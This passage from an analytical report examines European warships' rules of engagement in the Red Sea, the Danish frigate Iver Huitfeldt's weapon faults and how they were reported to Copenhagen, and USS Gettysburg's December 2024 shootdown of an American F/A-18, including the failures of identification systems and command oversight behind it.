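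That left the 76 mm gun, which had problems too. The captain estimated that about half its shells exploded too early, some of them close to the ship. The shells came from batches produced in 1989 and 1992, but investigators could not reproduce the failure rate when another frigate fired shells from the same batches. *Danish Frigate Cuts Red Sea Mission Short After Technical Issues* (Naval News, 2024) reported that Iver Huitfeldt had borrowed both of its 76 mm guns from other ships before it sailed. The guns passed their tests, but observers wondered whether they worked properly with the rest of the ship.

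When the missiles would not fire on 9 March, the crew first suspected the radar, which also guides missiles. During training in Britain the previous year, they had at least twice had trouble passing data between the radar and the combat system. They had blamed the simulated conditions and changed how they operated the equipment. The Danish procurement agency already knew of a software weakness that could lock the system if an operator acted in a particular way, and the crew thought they were seeing this weakness again.

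On 13 March the agency told the ship to use the radar only for air warning and to guide missiles with its other fire-control system. This mistaken advice left the captain without his main means of guiding missiles for eight days. The agency then lifted the restriction, after concluding that the fault was probably in a launcher and of a kind nobody had recorded before. The crew had also accidentally set off an error in the combat system, but only after the launchers had stopped working. The reports of a radar fault therefore described an early diagnosis that the investigators later dropped.

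Maritime Danmark's *Iver Huitfeldt affyrede både missiler og kanoner* reported the captain's view that the ship was never defenceless. He said that Sea Sparrows had destroyed the first three drones, which fits the three missiles in the official account. The Defence Command judged that losing the missiles for half an hour posed a limited risk against drones, because the crew could still use their main anti-drone weapon. It thought the risk would have been greater, or high, if the Houthis had fired missiles at the same time. The captain judged that the faults could have been decisive if more threats had appeared.

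He did not need approval to fire at the fourth drone, but that pre-delegated authority was no help when the launcher failed. He relied instead on a second weapon and a crew that had trained to carry on when the first one failed. He also had enough time, because the target was a drone. A ballistic missile would have arrived before the crew had established why the launcher was not responding.

### How news of the faults reached Copenhagen

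The way the faults were reported did more political damage than the faults themselves. The captain told his superiors within days, but the information became vaguer as it moved up the chain of command.

| Date in March 2024 | Who was told | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Defence Command | The ship had shot down four drones and had some trouble with its systems, which the captain still trusted |
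| 10 | Specialists at Defence Command and the procurement agency | Shells were bursting early, the radar seemed faulty and missiles had failed to fire |
| 11 | The chief of defence, General Flemming Lentfer | Errors in fire control and many early explosions could have been decisive in a larger attack |
| 13 | Party leaders and two parliamentary committees | The ship had shot down four drones; Lentfer did not mention the faults |
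| 15 | The defence ministry | One line: problems with weapon systems were being fixed |

On 11 March the captain thought the ship could carry on. On 14 March, after the restriction on the radar, he told Lentfer that it should move to a less dangerous area. His superiors agreed and sent the ship to help protect the American carrier. The ministry telephoned about the one-line message the next day and heard that the problem was a radar, that engineers were working on it, and that an American warship was covering the frigate. Nobody described the matter as urgent, so the two sides left the details to a meeting on 18 March.

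The Defence Command and the ministry later disagreed about what was said at that meeting. The Defence Command first reported that it had told the ministry about the shells and the fire-control trouble. None of the five ministry managers present remembered this, and their colleagues' notes did not mention it. After checking its own records, the Defence Command withdrew the claim. Troels Lund Poulsen, the defence minister, described this sequence to parliament in May, in Forsvarsministeriet's *Talepapir til FOU samrådsspørgsmål B vedr. hændelsen på Iver Huitfeldt* (2024). He said there had been opportunities to inform the politicians and that the whole affair had frustrated him.

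By then the government had dismissed Lentfer, the most senior officer in the Danish forces, for failing to pass on the captain's confidential report of the malfunctions. The dismissal came on 3 April, after the defence news site Olfi published the report's contents. The captain confirmed the malfunctions the next day, when the ship docked in Korsør, according to Reuters' *Danish Frigate Suffered Weapon System Failure in Red Sea Combat* (2024). The captain, who had fired the weapons, kept the minister's praise for completing his task.

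The affair matters for delegation because a government that lets captains fire on their own judgement relies on them, and on everyone above them, to report whether their ships can still fight. Before sailing, the captain had rated his ship at 95 percent of its operational capability. He had also warned that the extra burden of inexperienced newcomers might exhaust the rest of the crew. Superiors who saw only the percentage would have had a better impression of the ship than he had.

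### Mandates, speed and mistakes

A tighter mandate might slow a captain down by adding people to consult, and might prevent mistakes by requiring better evidence. The European cases are a poor test of either idea, partly because their mandates were not much tighter on when a captain could fire in defence. The EU kept its ships out of strikes on land but allowed them to fire at an imminent threat to themselves or others, as American rules allow American ships to do.

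Hessen's engagements are the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because the ship fought under one mandate throughout. In February its crew had time to call the drone, contact their allies and consult a command. On 6 April, just after a change of watch, the Houthis fired ballistic missiles at the ship while it was protecting a merchant vessel. In marineforum's *A (no longer quite so) new threat to the fleet?*, Andreas Uhl credited an attentive watch that reacted immediately and departed from traditional doctrine. He also credited luck, because the frigate was not designed to stop such missiles and the ones it hit were relatively slow.

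According to Business Insider's *German frigate Hessen sailors were on watch 12 hours a day* (2024), the German military said the crew would have had about ten seconds to bring weapons to bear in the worst case. This was close to the American captains' estimates. Ten seconds was too short to call everyone to battle stations, so the crew worked six hours on and six hours off for the whole mission, with enough people always in place to fight. The rules had not changed between February and April. Whether the crew had time to ask anyone depended on the kind of incoming weapon and how far away it was when they saw it.

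There were too few engagements to rank the navies on safety. Hessen repelled four Houthi attacks and fired once on a friendly target, which makes one mistake in five engagements. A crew with a one-in-fifty chance of error each time would still make at least one mistake over five engagements about 10 percent of the time. A crew that misidentified one target in ten would have a 59 percent chance of making none. Caio Duilio's clean record over three drones is therefore almost no evidence of how safe the Italian rules were.

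The ships also differed in ways unrelated to their mandates. Hessen had just arrived, its crew had never fought, and it had only partial access to its allies' networks. Languedoc and Caio Duilio shot at drones that their governments said were coming toward them, which is better evidence of hostile intent than Hessen had. On 20 March, a helicopter gunner from another French frigate, Alsace, destroyed a drone with a machine gun from close enough to see his target. Changing the rules would not have given Hessen's captain that certainty about a distant track.

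Better links between allies might have put the Reaper on his screens with a friendly label, but they would not have removed the danger of friendly fire altogether. Ten months later, the cruiser Gettysburg fired on American jets from its own strike group.

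## The night USS Gettysburg fired on American jets

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two SM-2 missiles at two F/A-18F Super Hornets that were coming in to land on the carrier USS Harry S. Truman. The first missile destroyed one jet moments after its pilot and weapon systems officer ejected. The second passed close behind the other jet, which landed safely. Gettysburg's crew also targeted a third aircraft but did not fire at it.

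The Navy released its investigation on 4 December 2025, along with reports on three later accidents in the Truman group. Censors removed more from the Gettysburg report than from the other three, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). Much of what the public knows therefore comes from journalists who read the report and from officials who briefed them. Their accounts differ on several points, including the report's length. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) gives 152 pages, while RNA Media's *US Navy Friendly-Fire Shootdown In Red Sea* (2025) gives 600. The Air Force Times figure is safer because the article quotes the report at length, and the larger number may cover all four reports.

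### The times

Air Force Times put the two launches at 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Zulu time (UTC) on 21 December. Yemen is three hours ahead, so it was 2:25 and 2:26 a.m. there on 22 December, which is why the incident has two dates.

Other accounts give local times that do not match. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the first crew watched the missile "shortly before 2 a.m. local time". Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, put the shootdown at around 3 a.m. in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, an early 2025 essay for Station HYPO. A ship's clocks can differ from those on the nearest coast, but moving 2:25 by an hour gives 1:25 or 3:25, and neither fits these descriptions well. The Zulu times are more precise and come from an account of the investigation.

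Air Force Times did not give a time zone for the events earlier in the evening. It probably used Zulu throughout, and the table converts its times on that assumption.

| Yemen time | Zulu time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21 December, about 8 p.m. | About 5 p.m. | Truman launches the strikes on Yemen |
| About 9 p.m. to just after midnight | About 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. | Link 16 is down |
| Not published | Not published | The Houthis attack the strike group; strike jets move to air defence; Gettysburg's captain questions the change; aircraft return to the carrier |
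| 22 December, 2:25 a.m. | 11:25 p.m. | Gettysburg fires at the first jet; the strike group's staff receives the first report of an engagement |
| 2:26 a.m. | 11:26 p.m. | Gettysburg fires at the second jet |
| Not published | Not published | Gettysburg targets a third aircraft and stops before firing |

The two shots were 92 seconds apart, according to WHRO's *Navy finds USS Truman's stint in Red Sea was marred by preventable accidents* (2025). If both launch times are right to the minute, the ship fired the first missile less than 30 seconds after 2:25 and the second less than 30 seconds before 2:27.

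### A week in the Red Sea

According to most accounts, the Truman group had been in the Red Sea for a week when Gettysburg fired. Business Insider and The War Zone both give seven days, and Fabey's *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment in Red Sea region* gives about a week. Air Force Times reported that Truman had arrived ten days before the incident, but also that Gettysburg followed on 18 December, four days after the carrier. That would mean Truman arrived on 14 December, which is seven days before the shots by the Zulu calendar, not ten.

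The War Zone reported that Gettysburg returned to the Red Sea three days before it fired on the jets, which agrees with the return date of 18 December. The cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, was the group's air and missile defence commander. He had therefore been back with the ships and aircraft he was defending for about three days when the group carried out its first strikes.

### The strikes and the Houthi response

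Truman launched strikes on Houthi targets in Yemen on the evening of 21 December. The War Zone reported that Gettysburg had not helped plan them. The carrier's air wing had prepared an air defence briefing for the night, but Air Force Times reported that the air and missile defence commander had not fully approved it and that not every unit involved had received it.

Link 16 went down about an hour after the launch and stayed down for roughly three hours, so ships had to follow the fighters by radar, identification friend or foe (IFF) and voice radio.

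The network came back just after midnight, more than two hours before Gettysburg fired. If Air Force Times was using local time for the early evening, the interval was more than five hours. Either way, the cruiser fired after this outage had ended. The jets' position reports may still have been missing from its screens at 2:25, because Gettysburg had lost Link 16 repeatedly in the preceding days and hours.

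The Houthis answered the strikes with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. Sailors on Gettysburg told investigators that the response came "earlier than expected". The carrier strike group's ships and aircraft then spent several hours defending themselves.

American officials gave different counts of the weapons. Central Command said in a statement quoted by Fox News that its forces had shot down several attack drones and one anti-ship cruise missile during the operation. In The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*, an American official counted two cruise missiles and two drones, with reports of more drones in the air. The two counts may cover different periods. On either count, American forces shot down no more cruise missiles that night than the number of jets Gettysburg mistook for cruise missiles and fired on.

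In response to the early attack, the group moved some of the jets assigned to the strikes to defensive counter-air, which means patrolling near the ships to intercept incoming drones and missiles. Hodges told investigators that the change "surprised" him, and he called his superiors to voice concern.

Neither his words on that call nor the answer has been published. He had reason to worry about the change, even if it was sensible, because jets he might have expected to fly home on a known schedule were now moving around in the airspace where his ships were looking for missiles. His surprise also suggests that someone else made the decision, although he was in charge of the group's air defence.

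### How the jets came to look like missiles

As the aircraft returned to the carrier after their missions, some radio messages went unacknowledged. The attack seemed to be ending, but Business Insider reported confusion over whether it was over.

The watch in Gettysburg's combat information center (CIC) changed while the jets were returning, according to The Washington Times (2025). The sailors who took over saw the jets as unknown contacts. But WHRO reported that some watchstanders had been on duty for more than nine hours, so they had started before the strike aircraft took off.

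At about the same time, Gettysburg was landing its own MH-60R helicopter. A cruiser shuts down a large part of its main radar during a helicopter landing because the beams could harm the helicopter. The War Zone reported that radar coverage remained reduced until shortly before the engagements. When the crew restored it, the radar could have picked up aircraft it had not been tracking a few minutes earlier, and the watch would have had to identify them again.

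Eyer wrote that this happened to the first jet. In his account, Gettysburg detected it again after the helicopter operations, and someone identified it as a "vampire", the Navy's word for an incoming anti-ship missile. He wrote before the investigation was finished and relied on unnamed sources. The investigation supports his account of the reduced radar coverage and the mistaken label, but the published extracts do not confirm that the reduced coverage led directly to the mistake.

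Air Force Times reported that observers on Gettysburg believed all the friendly aircraft had landed. That belief would have made a new contact flying toward the carrier seem unlikely to be American. But at least three of the ship's own strike group's aircraft were still in the air. The crew of the German frigate Hessen had used similar reasoning ten months earlier, when no ally claimed the Reaper drone.

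The watch first labelled the two jets "unknown" rather than "friendly", which alone did not make them targets. Someone then had to decide that they were cruise missiles, and the published accounts do not show who did so, when, or on what evidence. The accounts also omit the jets' speed and height, so outsiders cannot tell how closely their tracks resembled those of the missiles the group had been fighting.

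### The first missile

The first jet, which Gettysburg destroyed, belonged to Strike Fighter Squadron 11, the "Red Rippers". It was flying as a tanker and had refuelled the second jet shortly before the shooting. Naval Air Force Atlantic, the command responsible for the squadron, told The War Zone that the first jet had been on a refuelling mission. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) instead described both jets as returning from airstrikes, and The Washington Times gave a similar account of the first.

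The tanker's crew had also looked for a Houthi attack drone without finding it. They saw Gettysburg launch the SM-2 and at first assumed it was going after that drone. The missile climbed, reached the top of its path and turned toward them.

"Are you seeing this?" the pilot asked the weapon systems officer, who sits behind him. The officer said he was watching it, and the pilot asked whether he wanted to get out. The pilot later told investigators that his life flashed before his eyes and that he could see no other option. He pulled the ejection handle without calling "eject" over the intercom.

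The pilot, call sign Fig, gave members of his squadron a fuller account of the ejection. A third party posted it on social media, and investigators verified it and included it in their report. Fig called the ejection "the most violent 5 seconds of anything I've ever experienced". The canopy disappeared, it went dark, and his arms and legs flailed until he felt the parachute open. He had just looked up and seen that the parachute was intact when he heard a loud pop, which he took to be the missile exploding.

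If his estimate covers the time from pulling the handle to the parachute opening, the crew ejected only about five seconds before the explosion. They had spent part of the missile's flight assuming it was meant for something else. If they had taken much longer to recognise the danger, they would probably have died.

Rescuers pulled both men from the water and returned them to Truman, one with minor injuries. The jet, which Business Insider valued at about $60 million, probably sank. A Navy helicopter crew nearby also saw a missile pass overhead and flash. The flash suggests that it was the first missile, since the second exploded in the water. The crew's commander told investigators that nobody had warned them before the ship fired.

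### The second missile

The second jet was about a minute behind, also on its way to land. Its pilot and weapon systems officer saw a missile from the cruiser hit the tanker, then saw another leave Gettysburg and correct its course toward them.

The crew sent several mayday calls, according to Business Insider, and tried to outrun the missile. The pilot lit the afterburners, which inject extra fuel into the exhaust for more thrust, and began evasive manoeuvres. The missile kept following. He told his colleague he thought they would have to eject, but then said "Give it one more second", with his hand on the ejection handle.

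He waited because he saw the missile's rocket motor fade and burn out. An SM-2 can still hit its target after that, but it is coasting and loses speed whenever it turns. The pilot estimated that this one passed "one to two plane lengths behind the aircraft", or about 18 to 37 metres for a Super Hornet. Both men felt the jet shake and saw the missile explode in the water. They then landed on Truman.

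Reports of the miss vary. Business Insider wrote that the missile passed a few feet away, much closer than the pilot estimated. WHRO wrote that it went under the jet. A missile could pass both behind and below an aircraft, so WHRO may be describing the same path.

Accounts also disagree on a more important point, which is whether Gettysburg's crew did anything to prevent the hit. *Stress of Houthi Combat Was a Key Factor in Series of Costly Navy Mishaps* (2025) reported that the ship stopped the missile shortly before impact, while The Washington Times reported that the missile deactivated before impact. The aircrew's account mentions neither. They saw the motor burn out, felt the missile go by and watched it hit the sea.

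An Aegis crew can destroy its own missile in flight, but if Gettysburg's crew had done so before impact, the missile would normally have broken up in the air. The crew might instead have disabled it in a way the aircrew could not see. That would help explain why it did not explode as it passed the jet, though it may have been too far away for its fuse to work. None of the passages journalists quoted from the report describes such a command. The aircrew's version is better supported, but it does not rule out the possibility that the ship's crew disabled the missile.

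Investigators found that the tanker crew was justified in ejecting and that the second crew, which stayed in its aircraft, would have been justified in ejecting too.

### The third jet and "Stop shooting at us"

Gettysburg's crew then nearly fired on another American aircraft, which Air Force Times identified as a third Super Hornet. According to WHRO, someone on board yelled "abort" and stopped the attack. Business Insider wrote that the crew targeted the aircraft but "never pulled the trigger", while Task & Purpose wrote only that the ship tracked it and did not fire.

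These words describe different degrees of danger. A ship tracks friendly aircraft too, but if somebody had to shout to stop the attack, the crew was already preparing to fire. The accounts do not name the person who shouted or give the time. They also do not explain whether that person had noticed something about the third track or had heard what happened to the first two jets.

The public did not hear about this aircraft for almost a year. Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down* quoted Central Command's 22 December statement, which described the loss of a single jet. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) acknowledged the near miss but left out the third aircraft, which journalists found in the investigation report itself.

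The strike group's judge advocate, a lawyer, was the first on its staff to see that something was wrong. At 2:25, the lawyer noticed blue tracks, which mark friendly forces, where the staff's tactical picture had earlier shown an anti-ship cruise missile. A call then came over a voice circuit: "Stop shooting at us."

Air Force Times did not identify the speaker. The words suggest someone in the air, most likely the second jet's crew, because the tanker's crew had ejected and the second crew was already sending mayday calls. A call from the second crew would probably have come after the second launch, but one from another aircrew that saw the first jet explode could have come before it. Without an exact time for the call, there is no way to tell whether Gettysburg fired again after being told to stop.

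The Navy uses the code word "Bittersweet" to warn everyone on a circuit that they may be firing at their own side. Commanders recognised the danger too late for this warning to save the first jet. Information about a possible friendly-fire incident spread over the next few minutes, but the strike group's battle watch captain, who runs the admiral's watch, gave no order to stop firing for almost five minutes after the first report.

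### What the captain ordered

Hodges believed he was defending the strike group against Houthi anti-ship cruise missiles. Investigators attributed the shots to his "decision to engage", and none of the outlets that read the report said that Aegis had launched on its own. The public evidence therefore points to human orders rather than automatic fire.

The timing fits that conclusion. The captain had 92 seconds between the first shot and the second, while other captains said they had 9 to 15 seconds to decide about a ballistic missile. However, he may have spent much of the 92 seconds on other tracks. The shout of "abort" is weaker evidence that people were controlling the third engagement, because a crew can also stop a launch in automatic mode by turning the firing key.

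It is less certain whether he gave one order or two. The War Zone quotes investigators referring to "the decision to shoot", in the singular, while Business Insider quotes them referring to "the decisions to shoot". The long gap makes separate orders more likely, but he could have approved both targets at once and left the watch to fire when each came within range. His exact words are not public.

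The published accounts also do not identify the Aegis setting. In any setting that leaves the launch to a person, the captain relies on the track's label, and at 2:25 Gettysburg's labels were wrong for at least two aircraft.

Hodges did not need the admiral's permission to fire, either as captain of his ship or as air and missile defence commander. It is unclear from the published accounts which authority he relied on.

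The strike group's staff received the first report of an engagement at 2:25, the same minute Gettysburg launched its first missile. Under command by negation, the staff had at most a few seconds to stop the first shot, but about a minute and a half to stop the second.

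## Why the checks around the captain failed

The admiral's veto was the last of several checks on Captain Justin Hodges's authority to fire. Before he gave any order, the watch in Gettysburg's combat information center (CIC) should have known when the jets were due back, seen their identification friend or foe (IFF) replies and Link 16 position reports, and challenged a label that did not fit. These checks failed together, partly because they depended on one another.

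In public, the Navy attributed the shootdown mainly to people's actions. U.S. Fleet Forces Command cited too little training with the strike group, a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser, and a lack of cohesion across the group. It did not mention equipment, although the investigators had described faults at length. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reported that no mechanical failures contributed, then listed faults in the cruiser's IFF and in a Hawkeye's radar. Both can be true if "mechanical" refers to the missiles and launchers, which worked. The faults were in the systems the crew used to tell friends from enemies.

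### The return plan

The simplest way to avoid shooting down returning aircraft is to agree on their routes, heights and times in advance. This works without a transponder or data link, but the ships' crews have to know the plan.

Investigators wrote that the strike and air defence plans were "not well understood on Gettysburg", according to The Aviationist. Members of the watch in the cruiser's combat information centre did not know the timing of the strikes, how the jets would leave and return, or how the Houthis might respond. These gaps help explain why observers on the ship could believe that every friendly aircraft had landed.

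Moving strike jets to air defence then changed a plan the crew had never learned. *Who Goes There*, a 1993 study by the US Office of Technology Assessment, cited the use of fighters and air defence missiles in the same area as a case where the danger of friendly fire was the main limit on tactics. Navies usually keep the two in separate zones or make sure the ships know exactly where the fighters are. In the Truman group, fighters patrolled near ships that were firing missiles, and Gettysburg's crew had no reliable way to track the fighters.

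The cruiser's crew had also had little practice with the carrier's aircraft. Gettysburg operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. Before the deployment, a shortage of oilers, which refuel other ships at sea, had cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days. According to Marine Corps Times, an official in the group told investigators that "we never really got a chance to learn from the integration". With more practice, the watch would have known what a normal return looked like, but they would still have needed a briefing to know which aircraft were still out that night.

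### IFF and Link 16

IFF and Link 16 appear to be independent checks. If each failed to identify a friendly aircraft one time in 20 and the failures were unrelated, both would fail on the same aircraft one time in 400.

But a single fault in Gettysburg's core interoperability system could weaken both checks, because both require the ship's computers to match the aircraft's signal with the right radar track. Early in the deployment, the Navy found "significant degradation" in that system, according to Business Insider. The problems affected network management, identification, mutual tracking and weapons coordination, among other functions.

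Watchstanders told investigators about several kinds of intermittent IFF failure. The War Zone quoted the Navy's shorthand for these failures, and the effects in the table are inferred from it.

| Reported fault | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Stale IFF video | An old reply stays on the screen after the aircraft has moved |
| No Mode 5 video | The latest encrypted military reply, the best evidence that an aircraft is friendly, does not appear |
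| IFF not correlating with CEC | The reply is not attached to the track that ships share through the cooperative engagement capability |
| Spiral tracks | The track curls away from the aircraft's real path |

In all these cases, the aircraft may have replied correctly. Kevin Eyer, the retired cruiser captain who wrote about the shootdown for Station HYPO, treated Mode 5 as the final check before firing. If the ship does not display Mode 5 replies, a crew can follow the whole procedure and still have no protection against shooting down a friendly aircraft.

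Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) cites an unnamed account of the investigation as saying that the ship's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average. If this second-hand figure is right, the systems failed about every two hours, or several times during a nine-hour watch.

A Navy officer who briefed reporters said the IFF software problem was "across the board" and not limited to cruisers. Other American ships had therefore been fighting with the same weakness, but none is known to have shot down an American jet. The software fault made the mistake more likely but cannot fully explain it.

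Link 16 had come back from its three-hour outage before Gettysburg fired, but the investigators also listed a problem with the messages each participant sends to report its own position and identity. A ship can be connected to the network and still lack a friendly aircraft's report. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the research organisation RAND, told Task & Purpose that the ship was not properly tracking the aircraft around it because both IFF and these position reports were faulty.

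### Radar coverage

The cruiser Gettysburg reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land. An E-2D Hawkeye radar aircraft can normally cover such a gap, but The War Zone reported that the radar on the one overhead was also having problems at about the same time.

Unlike the other problems, the helicopter landing was one the crew knew about in advance. A watch can prepare for a landing by noting where every friendly aircraft is and asking another ship to follow them for a few minutes. The Navy has not said publicly whether Gettysburg's watch did this. The watch was also changing at about that time, so some of the sailors who identified tracks after the landing may not have been following them before it.

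### How the watch came to trust faulty equipment

Investigators traced the error partly to "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working, according to Marine Corps Times. AP reported that they also faulted the CIC crew for relying too much on technology. Yet the faults had gone on for weeks, and several watchstanders could describe them in detail.

Sailors did not properly report the failures up the chain of command, and the strike group did little about the IFF problems it knew of. The Washington Times reported that the sailors who took over the watch while the jets were returning did not know that IFF was malfunctioning.

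Intermittent faults also encourage trust. If the systems failed 11 times a day for five minutes each time, they would still have worked for 96 percent of the day. Most of a watchstander's checks would have given the right answer, so someone who doubted every result would usually have found nothing wrong.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the mistaken belief matters. Suppose 1,000 unidentified contacts approach a carrier, of which 100 are missiles and 900 are friendly aircraft. If IFF is working well, it might fail to show 2 percent of the friendly replies, or 18 aircraft. The watch then sees 118 contacts without a reply, and 85 percent of them are missiles. If IFF fails to show half the replies, 450 friendly aircraft are silent, and only 18 percent of the silent contacts are missiles. A silent contact would look the same on the screen in both cases, but a captain would be right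 to treat it very differently.

Naval practice has tended to put the risk of such failures on the pilot. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Friend or Foe* (1989), the "burden of proof" had for years rested with the aircraft, and a ship's crew would almost certainly label an aircraft hostile and engage it if it failed to prove it was friendly. This practice makes sense only if the ship can receive the proof. The jets' crews had no way of knowing how unreliable Gettysburg's equipment was.

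### What the radar could show

Even without IFF and Link 16, the watch had evidence that the contacts were aircraft. Investigators referred to "multiple data points", but the published extracts do not list them. They probably included the jets' height and speed.

*US Navy Shooting Down Own Fighter Points to Larger Problem*, a piece on the opinion site Liberty Nation, quoted the tanker pilot's written account. He wrote that his jet was at 17,000 feet (about 5,200 metres) and 300 knots (about 560 km/h), and descending. An anti-ship cruise missile on its final run skims the water at 900 to 1,050 km/h. If the pilot was quoting his airspeed indicator, which reads low in thin air, his true speed was about 390 knots (720 km/h). That is closer to a missile's speed, but he was still much too high to match a missile on its final run. The former destroyer captain who spoke to Ziezulewicz had said that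 he would first assume a very similar contact was an F/A-18.

The pilot's figures may not describe the moment when Gettysburg fired. An unnamed source told Fox News that the jet was about 10 miles from the carrier, and an aircraft that close would normally be lower than 17,000 feet. Even at 3,000 feet, it would have been far above a sea-skimming missile. The label "cruise missile" therefore contradicted the measurements beside it, unless the watch saw misleading numbers because the radar had only just picked up the jet again or someone had confused its track with another.

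### Forceful backup and fatigue

The Navy requires crew members of any rank to speak up and stop a mistake, a duty it calls forceful backup. A sailor who noticed that a supposed cruise missile was flying at an aircraft's altitude should have said so and repeated it until someone answered.

Investigators found that watchstanders across the group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", but did not give the formal backup the Navy had trained and certified them to give. They also found the watchstanders' proficiency deficient and communication in the group ineffective and informal. The certification was therefore poor evidence of how the group would perform on its first night of strikes.

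Informal warnings are easy to miss in a CIC because the sailors there speak on several circuits at once. A standard warning that the recipient has to acknowledge is harder to miss. The War Zone reported that Gettysburg's crew was confused about what the ship was firing at, and that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

Some people missed the warning signs and others did not voice their concerns, according to Breaking Defense. Better training in speaking up can help only sailors who have doubts. A watchstander who believed that IFF was working had little reason to question a missing reply, so trust in the equipment weakened the human check on it.

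Backup worked once. According to WHRO, someone aboard shouted "abort" and stopped the attack on the third aircraft. People aboard could therefore stop an engagement despite the captain's authority, but nobody did so until the ship had fired twice.

The evidence on fatigue is less clear. Some watchstanders had been on duty for more than nine hours, and investigators thought "physiological and psychological factors" may have reduced the watch's ability to understand what was happening. Tired people are more likely to accept a label without checking it. But rest would not have given the sailors who had just taken over the information they lacked about the IFF fault.

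### Five minutes without an order

Command by negation depends on someone above the captain stepping in when a shot looks wrong. On the staff, that job fell first to the battle watch captain. Investigators wrote that this officer "did not negate an engagement" or order Gettysburg to break engage, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report.

An order to "break engage" stops an attack on a particular target, while "cease fire" is an order to stop shooting. In American air defence doctrine, "hold fire" is an emergency order that also requires the crew to keep missiles already in flight from hitting, if they can. The staff could therefore have tried to save the second jet even after the launch. Five minutes after the first report, more than three minutes had passed since the second missile was launched.

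The judge advocate noticed blue tracks on the staff's screens at 2:25 a.m., which shows that the correct information had reached the staff at about the time of the first launch. But identifying aircraft was not the judge advocate's job, and the officer who had a duty to intervene gave no order.

Investigators also found that the admiral should have stopped the ship from firing on the second jet. Martin told Task & Purpose that subordinate commanders have some freedom to act, but superiors must override orders that could be wrong or dangerous. The Navy has not published where the admiral was at 2:25 or when he learned of the engagement. Without those facts, it is easier to defend the finding as a criticism of the staff, who had about 90 seconds and a screen showing friendly tracks, than as a criticism of the admiral himself.

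Gettysburg's watch would also have had to hear any order from the staff to cease fire. The battle watch captain gave no such order for almost five minutes, so any earlier calls to cease fire, possibly including "Stop shooting at us", must have come from other people. If the watch did not hear those calls, they might also have missed one from the staff, although the staff could have used several circuits and demanded an acknowledgement.

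The captain's superiors also had weeks to act. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who had been the fleet commander, wrote in his endorsement of the investigation that he himself had failed to assess the total risk building up in the group. He thought an accurate assessment would have led to "more effective backup". The Navy has not said whether anyone considered giving another ship the air defence role while Gettysburg's crew caught up and its equipment was unreliable.

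### The verdict on the captain

Investigators concluded that Hodges's decision to engage was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and that action at several levels could have prevented it. (The War Zone prints "responsible" instead of "reasonable", unlike four other outlets.) They also wrote that earlier actions and decisions, "both in and beyond his control", had constrained him. He had little awareness of what was happening around the ship, and his watch could not help him regain it.

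The two findings seem to conflict, because it is hard to blame a captain for not knowing what his equipment and crew failed to show him. The investigators avoided the conflict by measuring the decision against the "totality of information available" to him, which can include information he had not noticed or asked for. They also wrote that he had the ability "to have understood and mitigated both" the faulty equipment and the watch's weak proficiency.

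On that reasoning, the constraints explain the captain's mistake but do not make his decision prudent. A captain who knows that IFF is unreliable needs other evidence before firing at a contact that does not reply. The track's height or an answer from the carrier could have provided that evidence.

The reasoning is weaker if nobody had told the captain about the faults. Sailors had not reported them properly, and none of the published passages shows how much he knew. The phrase "ability to have understood" suggests that investigators held him responsible for what he should have known, which is a normal standard for a ship's captain. That standard is stricter than the standing rules of engagement, which judge a shot by the facts American forces knew at the time. The published findings do not establish whether he broke those rules.

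Investigators' full list of what he could control is not public. The division below is an inference from the published findings.

| Condition | Who could have changed it |
|---|---|
| Group exercise cut to two days | The Navy's fleet commanders |
| Gettysburg away from the group for 38 of 45 days | The admiral and the fleet commanders |
| Faulty IFF software | The Navy and its contractors |
| Watch unaware of the IFF fault | Hodges and his officers |
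| Watch unaware of the return plan | The strike planners, and Hodges by insisting on a briefing |
| Helicopter landing and watch change during the jets' return | Mostly Hodges, unless the helicopter was short of fuel |
| Trouble with the Hawkeye's radar | The carrier's air wing |

The findings are therefore consistent, but they leave much of the responsibility with other people. They also fit the second shot better than the first, because by then Hodges had had another 92 seconds to check the track's height or ask whether the carrier still had aircraft in the air.

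### If Hodges had needed permission for the first shot

A rule requiring the admiral's permission might have left enough time to ask for it. If the contact was 10 nautical miles from the carrier, a cruise missile in its position flying at 290 metres per second would have arrived in about 64 seconds. A call and an answer might have taken 20 seconds. The watch could have called earlier if it had classified the contact as a missile farther out, but the time at which it did so is not public.

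The staff's answer would have depended on where they looked. Their tactical picture had also shown a cruise missile until about 2:25. Ships share tracks and labels, so the mistake on the staff's screen may have come from Gettysburg. An officer who checked only that screen before the tracks turned blue would probably have approved the shot based on the same error as the captain.

The carrier's air controllers had better information because they were bringing the jets in to land. An officer who asked them could have learned that the contact was a tanker, but the answer might not have come in time, since the carrier and the cruiser had been giving aircrews conflicting information.

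A permission rule would also have required Gettysburg to hold fire until it got an answer. If the battle watch captain had still stayed silent for five minutes, the ship would not have fired on either jet. But a real cruise missile would have reached the carrier long before the five minutes were up, and the Houthis had fired real ones that night.

The admiral also could not have taken away all of Hodges's authority. The rule would have limited him only as the group's air defence commander. As captain of his ship, he could still have fired in unit self-defence without permission if he believed that a missile was heading for the carrier.

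A permission rule might have prevented the first shot, but the evidence does not show that it probably would have. The finding that watchstanders had enough information and time does not change this, because it covers people "across" the group, and the information was of little use until someone combined it. A request to the staff would have given them a reason to combine it, but they might still not have asked the carrier.

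### The second shot

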